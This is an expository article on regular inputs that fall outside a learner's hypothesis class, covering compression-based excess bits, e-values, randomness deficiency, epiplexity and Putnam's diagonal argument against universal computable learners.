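# Regular inputs that a learner's model rules out: how they arise and how often they occur in use

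## Hypothesis classes, probability and structure

In statistics and machine learning, a learner is a procedure that uses the data it has received to assign probabilities to future data. Every learner has a limited set of patterns it can use, and some inputs follow a very simple rule outside that set. A standard example is a learner that treats a string of 0s and 1s as independent coin tosses and receives the string 010101... The learner never predicts the next symbol better than chance, however long the alternation continues.

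Neth (2026), in *Gruesome predictions*, works through two versions of this learner, with green and blue emeralds in place of coin tosses. One version assumes a fair coin from the start, so it learns nothing from any data. After 99 green emeralds, its probability that the hundredth is green is still one half. The other version leaves the coin's bias open and begins by giving each possible number of 1s the same probability. After n symbols, k of them 1s, its probability that the next symbol is a 1 is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which gets close to 1 after a long run of 1s. On the alternating string, however, the numbers of 0s and 1s never differ by more than one. After twenty symbols, the probability of a 1 is 11/22, or one half. After twenty-one, the symbol that comes next has probability 11/23, which is slightly worse than a guess.

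This learner keeps only the count of heads, so it misses any pattern in their order. Schwarz, in *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, compares the alternating tosses HTHTHTHTHTHTHTHTHTHT with the irregular THHTHTHHTTTHHTTHTHHT. Both contain ten heads. A learner that ignores order must give the two strings the same probability, and must still do so if an H is added to the end of each, so its forecast for the twenty-first toss is the same in both cases. Schwarz reasonably thinks that a sensible forecaster would lean towards H after the first string and have no view after the second. The learner has enough data to do this but lacks the hypothesis that the tosses alternate, which would be enough even with a small prior probability. If a learner starts with probability 0.999 on a fair coin and 0.001 on strict alternation beginning with heads, each toss that fits the alternation doubles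 the odds in its favour, and after twenty tosses they are about 1,000 to 1.

A learner's hypothesis class is the set of patterns or probability distributions it can represent and choose between, and its model is the distribution it currently uses to predict. Statisticians call it misspecification when the process that produces the data lies outside the class. Kato, Tax and Loog (2022), in *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification*, stress that even infinite data takes the learner only to the best member of its class. Their example is a driving system at a fork in the road. The right answer is "left lane or right lane", but the system can only represent a single bell curve, so it predicts the average of the two and steers between the lanes. Its estimate of its own uncertainty does not reveal the error, because that estimate only compares bell curves with one another.

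It is harder to say which functions belong to a neural network's hypothesis class. A well-known theorem shows that a large enough network can represent practically any function, but Kato and colleagues add that the network may need an exponential number of units and that training is not guaranteed to find the function. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) mentions the option of counting only the models that a given training procedure can reach with a given architecture. This definition is probably more helpful for networks that people use in practice.

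### Prediction as compression

The surprisal of an input, measured in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that a model gives it. An event with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. The probabilities of successive symbols multiply, so their surprisals add.

A string's surprisal is also approximately its length in bits after compression by arithmetic coding, a method that turns any predictive model into a compressor. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains how it works. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first symbols in proportion to the model's probabilities. It keeps the piece for the symbol that occurred, then divides that piece in the same way for each later symbol. In the paper's example, the string AIXI, the letter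 A narrows the interval to between 0 and 0.45, and the I after it narrows it to between 0.09 and 0.36. The width of the final interval equals the probability of the whole string, and the coder records a binary fraction that identifies the interval. Less probable strings have narrower intervals, which need fractions with more digits. The fraction is at most two bits longer than the surprisal, and a decoder with the same model can repeat the divisions to recover the string.

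A compressor can also be converted into a predictor by assigning probability 2 to the power minus L to a string it shortens to L bits. This works even with gzip, the everyday file compressor. Predicting well and compressing well are therefore the same thing. Language models train on compressed length. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the compressed length of a text as the sum, over its tokens (words or pieces of words), of minus log2 of the model's probability for each.

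Delétang and colleagues tested how well a model compresses data unlike its training data. They trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, only on Wikipedia text. The model had 3.2 million parameters and compressed Wikipedia text to 17.0% of its original size. It expanded photographs to 215.8% and recorded speech to 228.2%, close to the 224.0% for random bytes. The image format PNG compressed the same photographs to 61.7%, and the audio format FLAC compressed the speech to 30.3%. The photographs and speech therefore contained regularities, but the Transformer assigned them about as little probability as it assigned random bytes.

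Kolmogorov complexity, a concept from the theory of computation, measures structure in a way that does not depend on any one learner. *The Miraculous Universal Distribution* (Kirchherr, Li and Vitányi, 1997) defines the Kolmogorov complexity of a string as the length of the shortest program that prints the string without any input. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a constant. No program can compute the complexity of every string, but the length of any program that prints a string is an upper bound on its complexity. A structured input is one that a short program can print, and an off-model input is a structured input whose pattern no hypothesis in the learner's class captures.

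In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald compares three strings of 10,000 bits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line loop can print. The second comes from a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the string can print it. The third is irregular but has about four times as many 0s as 1s, so it can be compressed somewhat. The coin learner with the open bias codes the third string in about 7,200 bits but needs about 8,100 for the first, because the only pattern it can use there is that a quarter of the symbols are 1s. It therefore assigns a lower probability to the string with the simplest rule than to one that is mostly chance.

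### Why low probability is not enough

Almost every long input has a low probability, so a low probability does not reveal that an input is off-model. Under a fair coin, each string of 1,000 bits has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, whether it alternates strictly or looks disordered. Vitányi, in *Randomness*, imagines a man whose supposedly fair coin has just come up heads a hundred times in a row. Accused of cheating, the man replies that every sequence of a hundred tosses is equally likely and that one of them had to come up. Classical probability theory provides no way to refute him after the event.

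Vitányi and his co-authors follow Laplace and answer by comparing two possible causes of the string. If tosses of a fair coin produced a string of n bits directly, its probability is 2 to the power minus n. If the tosses instead produced an m-bit program that prints the string, the probability is at least 2 to the power minus m. For a regular string, m is much smaller than n, so the second explanation is about 2 to the power (n − m) times more likely. The overwhelming majority of strings are irregular and have no such short program. Finzi and colleagues calculate that the probability of a fair coin producing a string that some program shortens by c bits or more is below 2 to the power minus c. For ten bits, that is less than one in a thousand.

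The evidence is therefore the difference between two description lengths. *Data Discovery and Anomaly Detection Using Atypicality* (2017) uses this difference to define an anomaly, calling a sequence atypical if it takes fewer bits to code by itself than with the best code for typical sequences. An input's excess bits are the size of this difference when the alternative code is chosen before the input arrives. Inspecting the input by eye is a poor substitute for the alternative code. Vitányi gives the string 01000110110000010100111001, which looks like coin tosses but is the start of a list of all binary strings in order (0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on).

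### Inputs that resemble off-model inputs

Rare inputs that the model covers are the easiest to confuse with off-model ones. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) note that a good language model should give "Cordelia went to the store" a lower probability than "He went to the store", since few people are called Cordelia. The name takes extra bits to encode, but the rest of the sentence is familiar to the model. A rare grammatical sentence can even get a lower probability than an ungrammatical one. GPT-2 gave "The moons emerge" a lower probability than "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. Across 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, Hu and colleagues confirmed their prediction that probability alone separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly.

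Random noise has a high surprisal under every model. Finzi and colleagues give the example of configuration files full of randomly generated access keys and hashes. A model that predicts such a key badly has missed no structure, because no other model does better. The output of a strong pseudorandom generator is a borderline case. The generator stretches a short secret seed into a long string, so the string has a short program and technically counts as structured. But if such generators exist, as cryptographers assume, no method that runs in a feasible time can tell their output from true noise without the seed, so for practical purposes it belongs with the noise.

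Adversarial inputs are distinguished by where they come from. Kirchherr and colleagues describe Bob, a street hustler who takes bets on a coin, and Alice, who watches and writes down 01010101010101010101. If a defect makes the coin alternate, the string is merely off-model for anyone who assumes fair tosses. But if Bob controls the coin, waits until Alice bets on the alternation, and then breaks the pattern, he has picked the input because of what her model predicts. An adversary's input may well be off-model too, but how often it occurs depends on the adversary's effort and is little guide to what ordinary use will supply.

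Some inputs are merely absent from training. In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that any statistical model would have to treat "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" and its reversal, "Furiously sleep ideas green colourless", as equally remote from English, since neither had ever occurred. Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, tested this with a very simple model of newspaper text, which predicts each word from the previous one using sixteen hidden word classes. The model rated Chomsky's sentence about 200,000 times likelier than the reversal (a difference of about 17.6 bits), because it could represent the sentence's pattern even though the sentence was new. *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (2025) reads Chomsky's claim more charitably, as saying that a probability model needs a theory of induction to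 draw such contrasts. On that reading, Pereira's word classes are the theory, and his result mostly agrees with Chomsky's claim.

A rough way to test whether a pattern was merely absent from the training data or is excluded by the hypothesis class is to add many inputs of that kind and retrain. If the pattern was merely absent, the gap closes. The coin learner would still forecast one half even if it trained on nothing but alternating strings. The case of the small Transformer that inflated photographs is less clear. Chinchilla 70B, a far larger Transformer also trained mainly on text, compressed image patches to 43.4% of their original size (not counting the size of the model itself), so the architecture does not exclude images. Someone who can retrain the small model may be able to fix it, but a user who has only the finished model gets the same bad predictions as if the class excluded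 the pattern. Distribution shift, a difference between the inputs in training and those in use, can introduce inputs of either kind.

### What the terms mean for a classifier

A language model assigns a probability to the text it receives, whereas an image classifier takes the image as given and assigns probabilities only to the possible labels. For an image classifier, "rates as near-impossible" can have two meanings.

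A classifier can rule out an input in the sense that it gives almost no probability to the right answer. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) comes close to showing this with vision-language models, which take in both images and text. It tested whether they could recognise a letter after a rotation, which is a highly regular change to an image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B recognised 1.92% of the rotated letters in Times New Roman, and Qwen3-VL-4B 0.58%, although both correctly rejected every pair that did not match. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better but still showed the same failure. These figures count answers, not probabilities, and a model strongly biased towards answering "no" would produce similar ones, so they do not prove that such networks cannot represent rotation.

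The other meaning involves a separate model of the inputs. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes the usual method, out-of-distribution detection, which computes a score for each input and flags the input if the score reaches a threshold. The score could be the input's surprisal under a density model, which assigns probabilities to inputs. Many detectors instead reuse the classifier's internal features or its confidence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) objects that these detectors pick up unusual features or uncertain predictions, and an input from a different distribution need not cause either. If none of the classifier's features respond to a pattern, an input with that pattern can get an ordinary score.

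A separate density model avoids that problem, but it is also a learner with its own hypothesis class. If the density model is the fair-coin learner, the alternating string of 1,000 bits has a surprisal of 1,000 bits, the same as every other string of that length, so no surprisal threshold can distinguish it from them.

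## Measuring how far an input lies outside a model

A second code can pick out the alternating string that a surprisal threshold misses. Let p(x) be the probability that the learner's model gives an input x, and let q(x) be the probability that the alternative code gives it. The excess bits of x are

log₂ q(x) − log₂ p(x).

The excess bits of an input x are its surprisal under the model p minus its surprisal under an alternative code q. An input that takes 100 bits under the model and 70 under the alternative has 30 excess bits. If the result is negative, the model codes the input in fewer bits than the alternative does.

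Almost any compressor or predictor can serve as q, provided that the tester chooses it before the input arrives and that its probabilities add up to at most 1. A compressor meets the second condition if no codeword is the beginning of another. Grünwald and Vitányi (2010), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, derive this from the Kraft inequality, under which the sum of 2^(−L) over all such codewords, where L is a codeword's length, is at most 1. Predictors also meet the condition, because *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) shows that any rule for forecasting each symbol from the earlier ones defines a probability distribution over whole strings.

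### Large excesses are rare when the model is right

Suppose that the inputs really do come from p. The average value of the ratio q(x)/p(x) is the sum, over every input x that p allows, of p(x) × q(x)/p(x). The two p(x) terms cancel, which leaves the sum of q(x), and that is at most 1. Markov's inequality states that a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 has a probability of at most 1/a of reaching a. An input has d or more excess bits when q(x)/p(x) is at least 2ᵈ, so

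probability under p of d or more excess bits ≤ 2⁻ᵈ.

The probability of twenty excess bits is therefore less than one in a million. Grünwald gets the same figure for a fair coin by counting the short codewords.

Statisticians call this result the no-hypercompression inequality. A breach of it is a sign of misspecification, because a breach is close to impossible if the model is right. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) reports one in a regression problem. For roughly the first hundred data points, an average over all the hypotheses in the class compressed the data substantially better than the best single hypothesis.

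The proof fails if q depends on x. Grünwald points out that after seeing any string, anyone can write a code that encodes that string as the single bit 1. A milder form of this mistake is easy to make. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values and Testing*, take twenty tosses with 14 heads and compare a fair coin with one that lands heads 70% of the time. The biased coin makes the tosses 5.18 times as likely, a gain of about 2.4 bits. But 70% is the frequency of heads in those same tosses. If a tester always picks the bias that fits best, the ratio averages about 6.3 for a fair coin instead of 1, so the 2⁻ᵈ bound does not apply. If the tester decides in advance to weight all biases towards heads equally, the same tosses have only about 1.3 excess bits.

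### Excess bits as the logarithm of an e-value

Polson and colleagues define an e-value as a non-negative quantity whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. The ratio q(x)/p(x) fits this definition for the hypothesis that x comes from p, so excess bits are the base-2 logarithm of an e-value. If a gambler starts with one dollar and bets on each symbol at the odds that p implies, splitting the money between the possible symbols in the proportions that q gives, the gambler ends with q(x)/p(x) dollars. Each excess bit is one doubling of the money.

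Independent e-values multiply, so excess bits add up across independent inputs. Five inputs with 4 excess bits each provide 20 bits of evidence against the model, although none of them would be remarkable alone. The tester must count every input, including those with negative scores, but can watch the total and stop at any time. This is allowed because of Ville's inequality, a stronger form of Markov's: if the model is true, the running ratio has a probability of at most 2⁻ᵈ of ever reaching 2ᵈ. Ordinary p-values lose their guarantee when the tester decides to stop based on the results so far. The drawback of excess bits is that they give a more cautious result. For 14 heads in twenty tosses, the p-value is 0.058, whereas 1.3 excess bits only give a bound of about 0.4.

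Vovk (2023), in *Testing exchangeability in the batch mode with e-values and Markov alternatives*, proves that if the inputs come from some distribution Q, the gambler's money grows fastest in the long run when q equals Q. A tester who suspects a particular pattern should therefore use a code designed for it.

### Randomness deficiency

A tester with no particular pattern in mind could, in theory, use the universal distribution as q. It gives a string x a probability of about 2^(−K(x)), where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x. The excess bits are then −log₂ p(x) − K(x), which theorists call the randomness deficiency of x. If p is a fair coin and x has n bits, the deficiency is n − K(x).

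*Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (Ebtekar, Wang and Janzing, 2025) shows that randomness deficiency detects everything that any computable e-value detects, up to a constant. This is because a program for q followed by the codeword for x is a description of x, so K(x) is at most the length of the program plus −log₂ q(x), up to a constant. The excess bits under q therefore cannot exceed the randomness deficiency by more than about the length of q's program.

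E-values grew out of this theory. *E-variables and tests of randomness for distribution classes* (2026) traces them to the randomness tests of the computer scientist Leonid Levin, and *The universal measure of nonstochastic objects* (2026) describes two versions of randomness deficiency as universal counterparts of p-values and e-values.

Ebtekar and colleagues give two examples of anomalies that an ordinary score can miss. One is a reading of exactly 0 from a bell curve centred on 0. No reading has a lower surprisal. But if readings are recorded to many decimal places, even 0 is improbable, and its description is very short. The other is a fault that makes every sensor in a system return the same idle value. Suppose there are ten sensors, each with 1,024 equally likely readings. A model that treats the sensors as independent uses 100 bits to encode any combination of readings. An alternative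 code could use one bit to indicate that all ten agree and ten bits to give the shared value, for a total of 11 bits, so the fault has 89 excess bits.

Randomness deficiency cannot be used directly because K(x) is uncomputable. Vovk describes his computable test as a "poor man's version" of it. *Adjusted Kolmogorov Complexity of Binary Words with Empirical Entropy Normalization* (2025) replaces K(x) with the output length of a real compressor and flags a string if that output is at least m bits shorter than the string's code length under the best-fitting coin model. The test is cautious because every other coin model gives a code at least as long.

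### The alternating string in numbers

A simple alternative code for the 1,000-bit alternating string uses the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator, a standard rule for forecasting a binary symbol from past counts. *Adaptive Context Tree Weighting* (2012) gives the probability that the next symbol is a zero, after *a* zeros and *b* ones, as (*a* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1). A learner that conditions on the previous bit keeps separate counts for symbols that follow a 0 and symbols that follow a 1.

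The first symbol of 0101... takes 1 bit. The 500 symbols that follow a 0 are all 1s. The first of these has probability 1/2, the second 3/4, the third 5/6 and the fourth 7/8, so they take 1, 0.42, 0.26 and 0.19 bits. The number of bits per symbol keeps falling, and all 500 together take 5.3 bits. The 499 symbols that follow a 1 are all 0s and take another 5.3 bits. The total is 11.6 bits, compared with 1,000 for the fair coin.

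| Code | Bits for the alternating string | Excess bits over a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1,000 | 0 |
| Coin with unknown bias, order ignored | 1,005 | −5 |
| Previous bit, all biases equally likely at first | 19 | 981 |
| Previous bit, Krichevsky–Trofimov | 12 | 988 |
| "Write 01 500 times" | a few dozen | over 950 |

The 19-bit code, the alternative that Vovk uses, needs more bits than the Krichevsky–Trofimov code because it starts with equal weight on all biases. *Context Tree Switching* (2011) explains that the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator corresponds to a starting distribution with extra weight near 0 and 1, which suits a string in which each symbol determines the next.

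The last row follows a method that Grünwald and Vitányi apply to a string of 9,999,999,999,999,999 ones. They write the number of ones in binary and add the pattern, for a total of about 55 bits. For the alternating string, the number 500 takes 9 bits and the pattern takes 2. Marking where each part ends takes about ten more, and the instruction to repeat adds some. This total is larger than the 12 bits above only because the 12 bits do not include a description of the Krichevsky–Trofimov code.

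After just twenty symbols, the alternating string already has 14 excess bits. A fair coin would produce an excess that large less than once in 16,000 strings. The Krichevsky–Trofimov code needs only about 22 bits for a million alternating symbols. On 1,000 real coin tosses, it needs on average only about 8 bits more than the fair-coin model.

A learner that ignores order must assign the same probability to all of the roughly 2 to the power 994.7 strings with 500 ones and 500 zeros. It therefore needs at least 994.7 bits to encode the alternating string, whatever its starting distribution. Vovk's test uses this limit to reject every order-ignoring model at once. Even under the best of these models, the alternating string has about 976 excess bits relative to his 19-bit code.

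### Taking a pattern for noise, or expecting the wrong one

The fair-coin learner treats the alternation as noise and loses about 1 bit per binary symbol, never more. Other models give a high probability to the wrong symbol, and their loss per symbol has no upper limit. After 98 ones in a row, the coin learner with the open bias gives the next 1 a probability of 0.99. If the rule is that a 0 follows every 98 ones, the 0 gets probability 0.01, a loss of 6.6 bits. A model that always gave 0.99 to a repeat of the previous symbol would need about 6,640 bits to encode the 1,000-bit alternating string.

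The small Transformer that expanded photographs made this second kind of error. A model that gave every byte value equal probability would have left the size unchanged. The Transformer did worse, so it must have put most of its probability on bytes that did not occur.

Confident errors raise the surprisal, so a threshold may catch them. A pattern that the model treats as noise leaves the surprisal at its usual level, and some patterns even lower it. For example, if a model expects a coin to land heads 90% of the time, a typical string of 1,000 tosses has a surprisal of about 469 bits, but 1,000 heads in a row have only 152. A threshold for high surprisal would miss this string, even though it has over 100 excess bits, since "write H 1,000 times" can be encoded in a few dozen. Some image detectors handle cases like this by subtracting a compressor's code length from the surprisal.

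### Structure depends on computing power

Randomness deficiency ignores how long a program takes to run, but no real tester can ignore it. Pseudorandom generators show how much running time matters. Finzi and colleagues describe a generator in the software library JAX that encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the seed as the key. If a secure generator stretches a 1,000-bit seed into a million bits, the output's randomness deficiency is about 999,000 bits.

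A fast alternative code q that lacks the seed would save almost no bits on the pseudorandom generator's output. If q regularly saved 20 bits, checking for that saving would be a fast test that the generator's strings often pass and truly random strings pass less than once in a million. No such test exists for a secure generator. But a tester who has the seed can build it into q in advance and reduce the output's million bits to almost nothing.

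Finzi and colleagues (January 2026) define two quantities that take computing power into account. Among all probability models that run within a time limit T, they choose the one with the smallest sum of program length and average surprisal on the data. That model's program length is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure that an observer with time T can extract. Its average surprisal is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that observer.

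Alternating strings have low epiplexity and low time-bounded entropy, since a tiny program predicts them. A string of n fair coin tosses has almost no epiplexity and n bits of time-bounded entropy. Finzi and colleagues prove that a secure pseudorandom generator's output looks almost the same as coin tosses to observers limited to polynomial time (the usual theoretical standard for a feasible computation). The output's time-bounded entropy is above n − 2 − nε, where ε is the tiny advantage a fast test could have in telling it from coin tosses, and its epiplexity is close to a constant. Its Shannon entropy, which ignores computing time, is only the length of the seed.

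An observer with limited computing power may also need to learn structure that an unlimited observer could do without. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. An unlimited observer can predict the grid by running the rules, but one with less time does better to learn which kinds of moving objects emerge and how they interact.

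Epiplexity is a property of a data source, not of a single input, so it cannot replace excess bits. It also takes a lot of work to estimate. One method trains a network on the data and adds up the gap between its loss and its final loss over the course of training. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither this method nor the main alternative naturally gives a signal for each batch of data that takes little compute. Excess bits under a fast code are more practical for individual inputs, but the result holds only for patterns that a fast code can use.

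### The deployment rate

The deployment rate at a threshold of d bits is the share of inputs met in use that have at least d excess bits:

R(d) = share of inputs x in use with log₂ q(x) − log₂ p(x) ≥ d.

If the inputs in use came from p, this share would be at most 2⁻ᵈ on average. A rate of 1 in 1,000 at a threshold of 20 bits is about a thousand times this bound. Showing that a rate is small takes a lot of data. If none of N independent inputs reaches the threshold, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/N, so 3,000 inputs that all fall below the threshold only show that the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000.

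A rate is hard to interpret without the length of the inputs, because small losses add up. A model that loses 0.02 bits on each token reaches 20 excess bits after 1,000 tokens, even though no part of the text follows a striking rule that the model misses. Excess bits per token help distinguish such a document from a short input with one strong pattern.

The choice of q also affects what a high rate means. If q is a large language model, it may code an input in few bits because it was trained on more text than the learner. Its program includes billions of parameters, so 50 excess bits are good evidence against p but do not show that the input has a short description. A q with a short program, such as the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, can show this. To show that the hypothesis class excludes the pattern, the tester must also compare q with the best hypothesis in the class, as Vovk does for models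 that ignore order.

A low rate is harder to interpret, because q also misses some regularities. Suppose a random block of 100 bits is repeated ten times. A program of little more than 100 bits can print the result, but the Krichevsky–Trofimov code that uses only the previous bit needs about 1,000 bits to encode it, so the string has roughly zero excess bits over a fair coin. A file compressor that searches for repeats would detect the repetition. Neither code would detect the regularity in the binary digits of π, even though a short program can print them.

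Testers can reduce this problem by averaging several codes. The average of m codes gives every input at least 1/m of the highest probability that any of them gives it, so the average needs at most log₂ m more bits than the best code for that input. Averaging 1,000 codes therefore adds under 10 bits, and a learner could mix the same codes into its own predictions. If a tester runs all 1,000 codes separately and reports the highest score without subtracting the 10 bits, the bound on false alarms rises from 2⁻ᵈ to 1,000 × 2⁻ᵈ. No set of codes that is practical to run covers every short program, so the measured rate leaves out patterns that all the codes miss.

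## Why every computable learner excludes some regular inputs

Adding hypotheses to a learner reduces the number of patterns it misses, but no computable learner can detect them all. The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved this in 1963, in an attack on Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which tried to define by formula how strongly evidence supports a prediction. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2016) sets out two conditions that Putnam thought such a formula should meet, but that no formula can meet together. The formula should be computable, and it should eventually detect every pattern that a program can generate, so that its probability for the pattern's next symbol rises above one half and stays there.

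### The diagonal construction

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short modern version of the proof. Take any computable predictor for strings of 0s and 1s, and build a string against it:

1. Run the predictor on the string so far to get its probabilities for the next symbol.
2. Add the symbol with the lower probability, or a 0 if the two are equal.
3. Go back to step 1.

The two probabilities add up to 1, so the added symbol never has a probability above 1/2. The first n symbols together therefore have a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, which means a surprisal of at least n bits. Yet the string is completely regular, because the three steps form a program that prints it. Another predictor that ran this program would get every symbol right.

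The construction produces the alternating string 010101... when applied to the coin learner with the open bias. The learner's probability of a 1 starts at 1/2, so the tie rule adds a 0. The probability then falls to 1/3, so the next symbol is a 1. It returns to 1/2, which gives another 0, and then falls to 2/5, which gives another 1. A learner that keeps separate counts for symbols after a 0 and symbols after a 1 predicts this string easily, but the construction produces a different string for that learner, 001 followed by 0011 repeated forever.

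Carnap replied that he meant to cover only "laws of finite span", in which the next symbol depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. Putnam's example was a law that put red at every prime-numbered position, which Carnap thought no physicist would take seriously. Putnam answered that ordinary scientific methods could establish such a law, so a reconstruction of those methods should be able to establish it too. A computable learner can achieve Carnap's narrower goal by averaging over laws of every finite span. The diagonal string for that learner follows no law of finite span, so the disagreement is about whether anyone will ever meet such a string.

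Putnam also believed that scientists escape the problem because they test hypotheses as people propose them. Sterkenburg points out that this method finds the true pattern only if someone proposes it, and that no program can propose every computable pattern without also proposing some things that are not computable patterns. A Bayesian learner is in the same position if someone outside it keeps adding hypotheses. Each pattern can be learned by some predictor, as *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* notes, but no single computable predictor can learn them all.

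### How Solomonoff's predictor escapes

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, proposed a predictor that does learn every computable pattern. The simplest version averages over all computable hypotheses. If hypothesis i gives a string x the probability μᵢ(x) and has weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to at most 1, the average gives x the probability

ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + ...

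As with an average of several codes, the surprisal of x under the average ξ exceeds its surprisal under hypothesis i by at most log₂(1/wᵢ) bits. If a hypothesis has weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the difference is never more than 100 bits, even after a trillion symbols.

The weighted average over all computable hypotheses cannot itself be computable, because its own diagonal string would then be one of the patterns it learns, which is a contradiction. No program can list exactly the computable hypotheses, because some programs run forever without giving an answer and no general method can identify them all. Leonid Levin therefore included these programs in the class. The probabilities of the possible next symbols can then add up to less than 1, because a program may stop producing output. A program can list this larger class, and the weighted average over it is itself a member. This average is a version of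 the universal distribution for strings that continue indefinitely.

However, nobody can compute the average's predictions. A computer can approach the average's probability for a string from below by running more programs for more steps. But a prediction is the probability of the string with the next symbol added, divided by the probability of the string so far. Both estimates keep rising, so their ratio can move in either direction, and no computation can establish how close it is to its final value.

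Sterkenburg proves that a computer cannot even approximate the predictions from below. If it could, a program could build a string by adding 1s until the rising estimate for another 1 passes one half, then adding a 0, and repeating these two steps forever. Each run of 1s ends, because otherwise the string would finish with endless 1s, and the predictor must learn such a string, since it is computable. The resulting string is also computable, yet infinitely often the predictor gives another 1 a probability above one half and a 0 follows.

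A practical approximation of Solomonoff's predictor could limit the number of steps each program runs. But the limit makes the predictor computable, so it has a diagonal string of its own. Sterkenburg adds that the advice to approximate Solomonoff's predictor gives almost no guidance, since any computable predictor counts as an approximation for some choice of programming language.

The conflict is stronger for learners that assign probabilities to sentences. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) studies languages that can express arithmetic. If a learner must give probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic, no arithmetical formula can define its probabilities, so no program can compute them. Such a formula would define arithmetical truth, which the logician Alfred Tarski proved impossible. If the learner must give probability 1 only to every provable sentence,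 rather than every true one, a formula can define its probabilities, but a program still cannot compute them.

### How long the diagonal string must be

A short program prints the alternating string because the coin learner is itself a one-line rule. For a large network, the construction is much weaker. The program for the diagonal string has to include the predictor, so the string's Kolmogorov complexity is only guaranteed to be below about the predictor's size, plus a few bits for the loop and the string's length. The guaranteed randomness deficiency of the first n symbols is therefore roughly

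n − (size of the predictor in bits).

A network with 100 billion 16-bit parameters takes up 1.6 trillion bits. The construction guarantees excess bits for this network only on strings longer than about 1.6 trillion binary symbols, because printing a shorter string directly may take fewer bits than describing the network.

Language models choose between many tokens, which shortens the string somewhat. With 100,000 possible tokens, the least likely one always has a surprisal of at least 16.6 bits, so the guarantee begins at around 96 billion tokens, still far more text than anyone gives a model at once. The true threshold could be lower, because the least likely token usually has a much higher surprisal and the network's parameters may be compressible. The diagonal string could also happen to follow a simple rule, as it does for the coin learner, but the proof doesn't guarantee this.

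If the tester already has a copy of the network, they can choose in advance an alternative code that runs the network and gives probability 1/2 to the network's diagonal string. After 21 binary symbols, the string then has at least 20 excess bits. The saving comes from what the tester already has, as with a pseudorandom generator and its seed, so it does not show that the string has a short description.

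Each step of the construction runs the predictor once, so a program that produces the string this way takes slightly longer to run than the predictor does. A learner with more computing power can predict the first learner's diagonal string, but it must either do at least some of this extra work or find a shortcut.

### Existence and frequency

The proof shows that off-model inputs exist for every computable learner, but not how often they occur. Statisticians argued over a related result in 1985. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as forecast, so that rain falls on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that no forecaster is calibrated on every possible sequence of weather, because the chance of rain could depend on the forecast. In a simpler version, it snows exactly when the forecast probability of snow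 is below one half, so no forecaster can be calibrated.

Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* recounts the debate that followed. The statistician Mark Schervish showed that every forecaster fails on uncountably many sequences and concluded that failure is as normal as success. Dawid replied in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (1985) that any computable Bayesian forecaster gives a combined probability of zero to the sequences on which all computable forecasters fail. This is not very reassuring, because it relies on the forecaster's own probabilities, which are in doubt. The fair-coin learner, for example, also gives probability zero to an endless alternation.

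Belot argues that failure is typical if typicality is measured by topology instead of probability. The proof uses a game in which two players take turns adding finite stretches of symbols to a sequence. One wants the forecaster to end up calibrated. On each turn, the other adds symbols by the diagonal rule until the forecaster's average error is at least a quarter, either on the days with forecasts below one half or on the rest. The second player can do this on every turn, however long the first player's stretches are, so the forecaster never ends up calibrated.

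However, topological typicality is a poor guide to frequency. For a forecaster who always gives heads a probability of one half, Belot's theorem implies that sequences in which half the tosses come up heads in the long run are atypical, but a fair coin produces such a sequence with probability 1.

How often off-model inputs occur depends on the processes that supply the inputs, and neither side's theorem describes those processes. The universal distribution gives simple patterns extra weight, which raises the average loss from missing them, but even it may give a large network's long diagonal string a probability as low as 2 to the power minus 1.6 trillion. Ordinary patterns that a learner's designers left out are more likely to cause trouble than such strings.

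### Settling on the nearest hypothesis

When a Bayesian learner's class excludes the process behind the data, more data usually makes the learner more confident in one of its wrong hypotheses. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, traces this result to the statistician Robert Berk's work of 1966. The learner's probability concentrates on the hypothesis nearest to the truth, with distance measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P is the true distribution of each symbol and Q is a hypothesis, the divergence is

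D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log₂(P(y)/Q(y)),

where the sum runs over the possible symbols y. This is the average number of extra bits per symbol that a code based on Q needs. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives the conditions for a finite class with independent data: every hypothesis starts with a positive probability, the divergences are finite, and one hypothesis is nearer than all the others.

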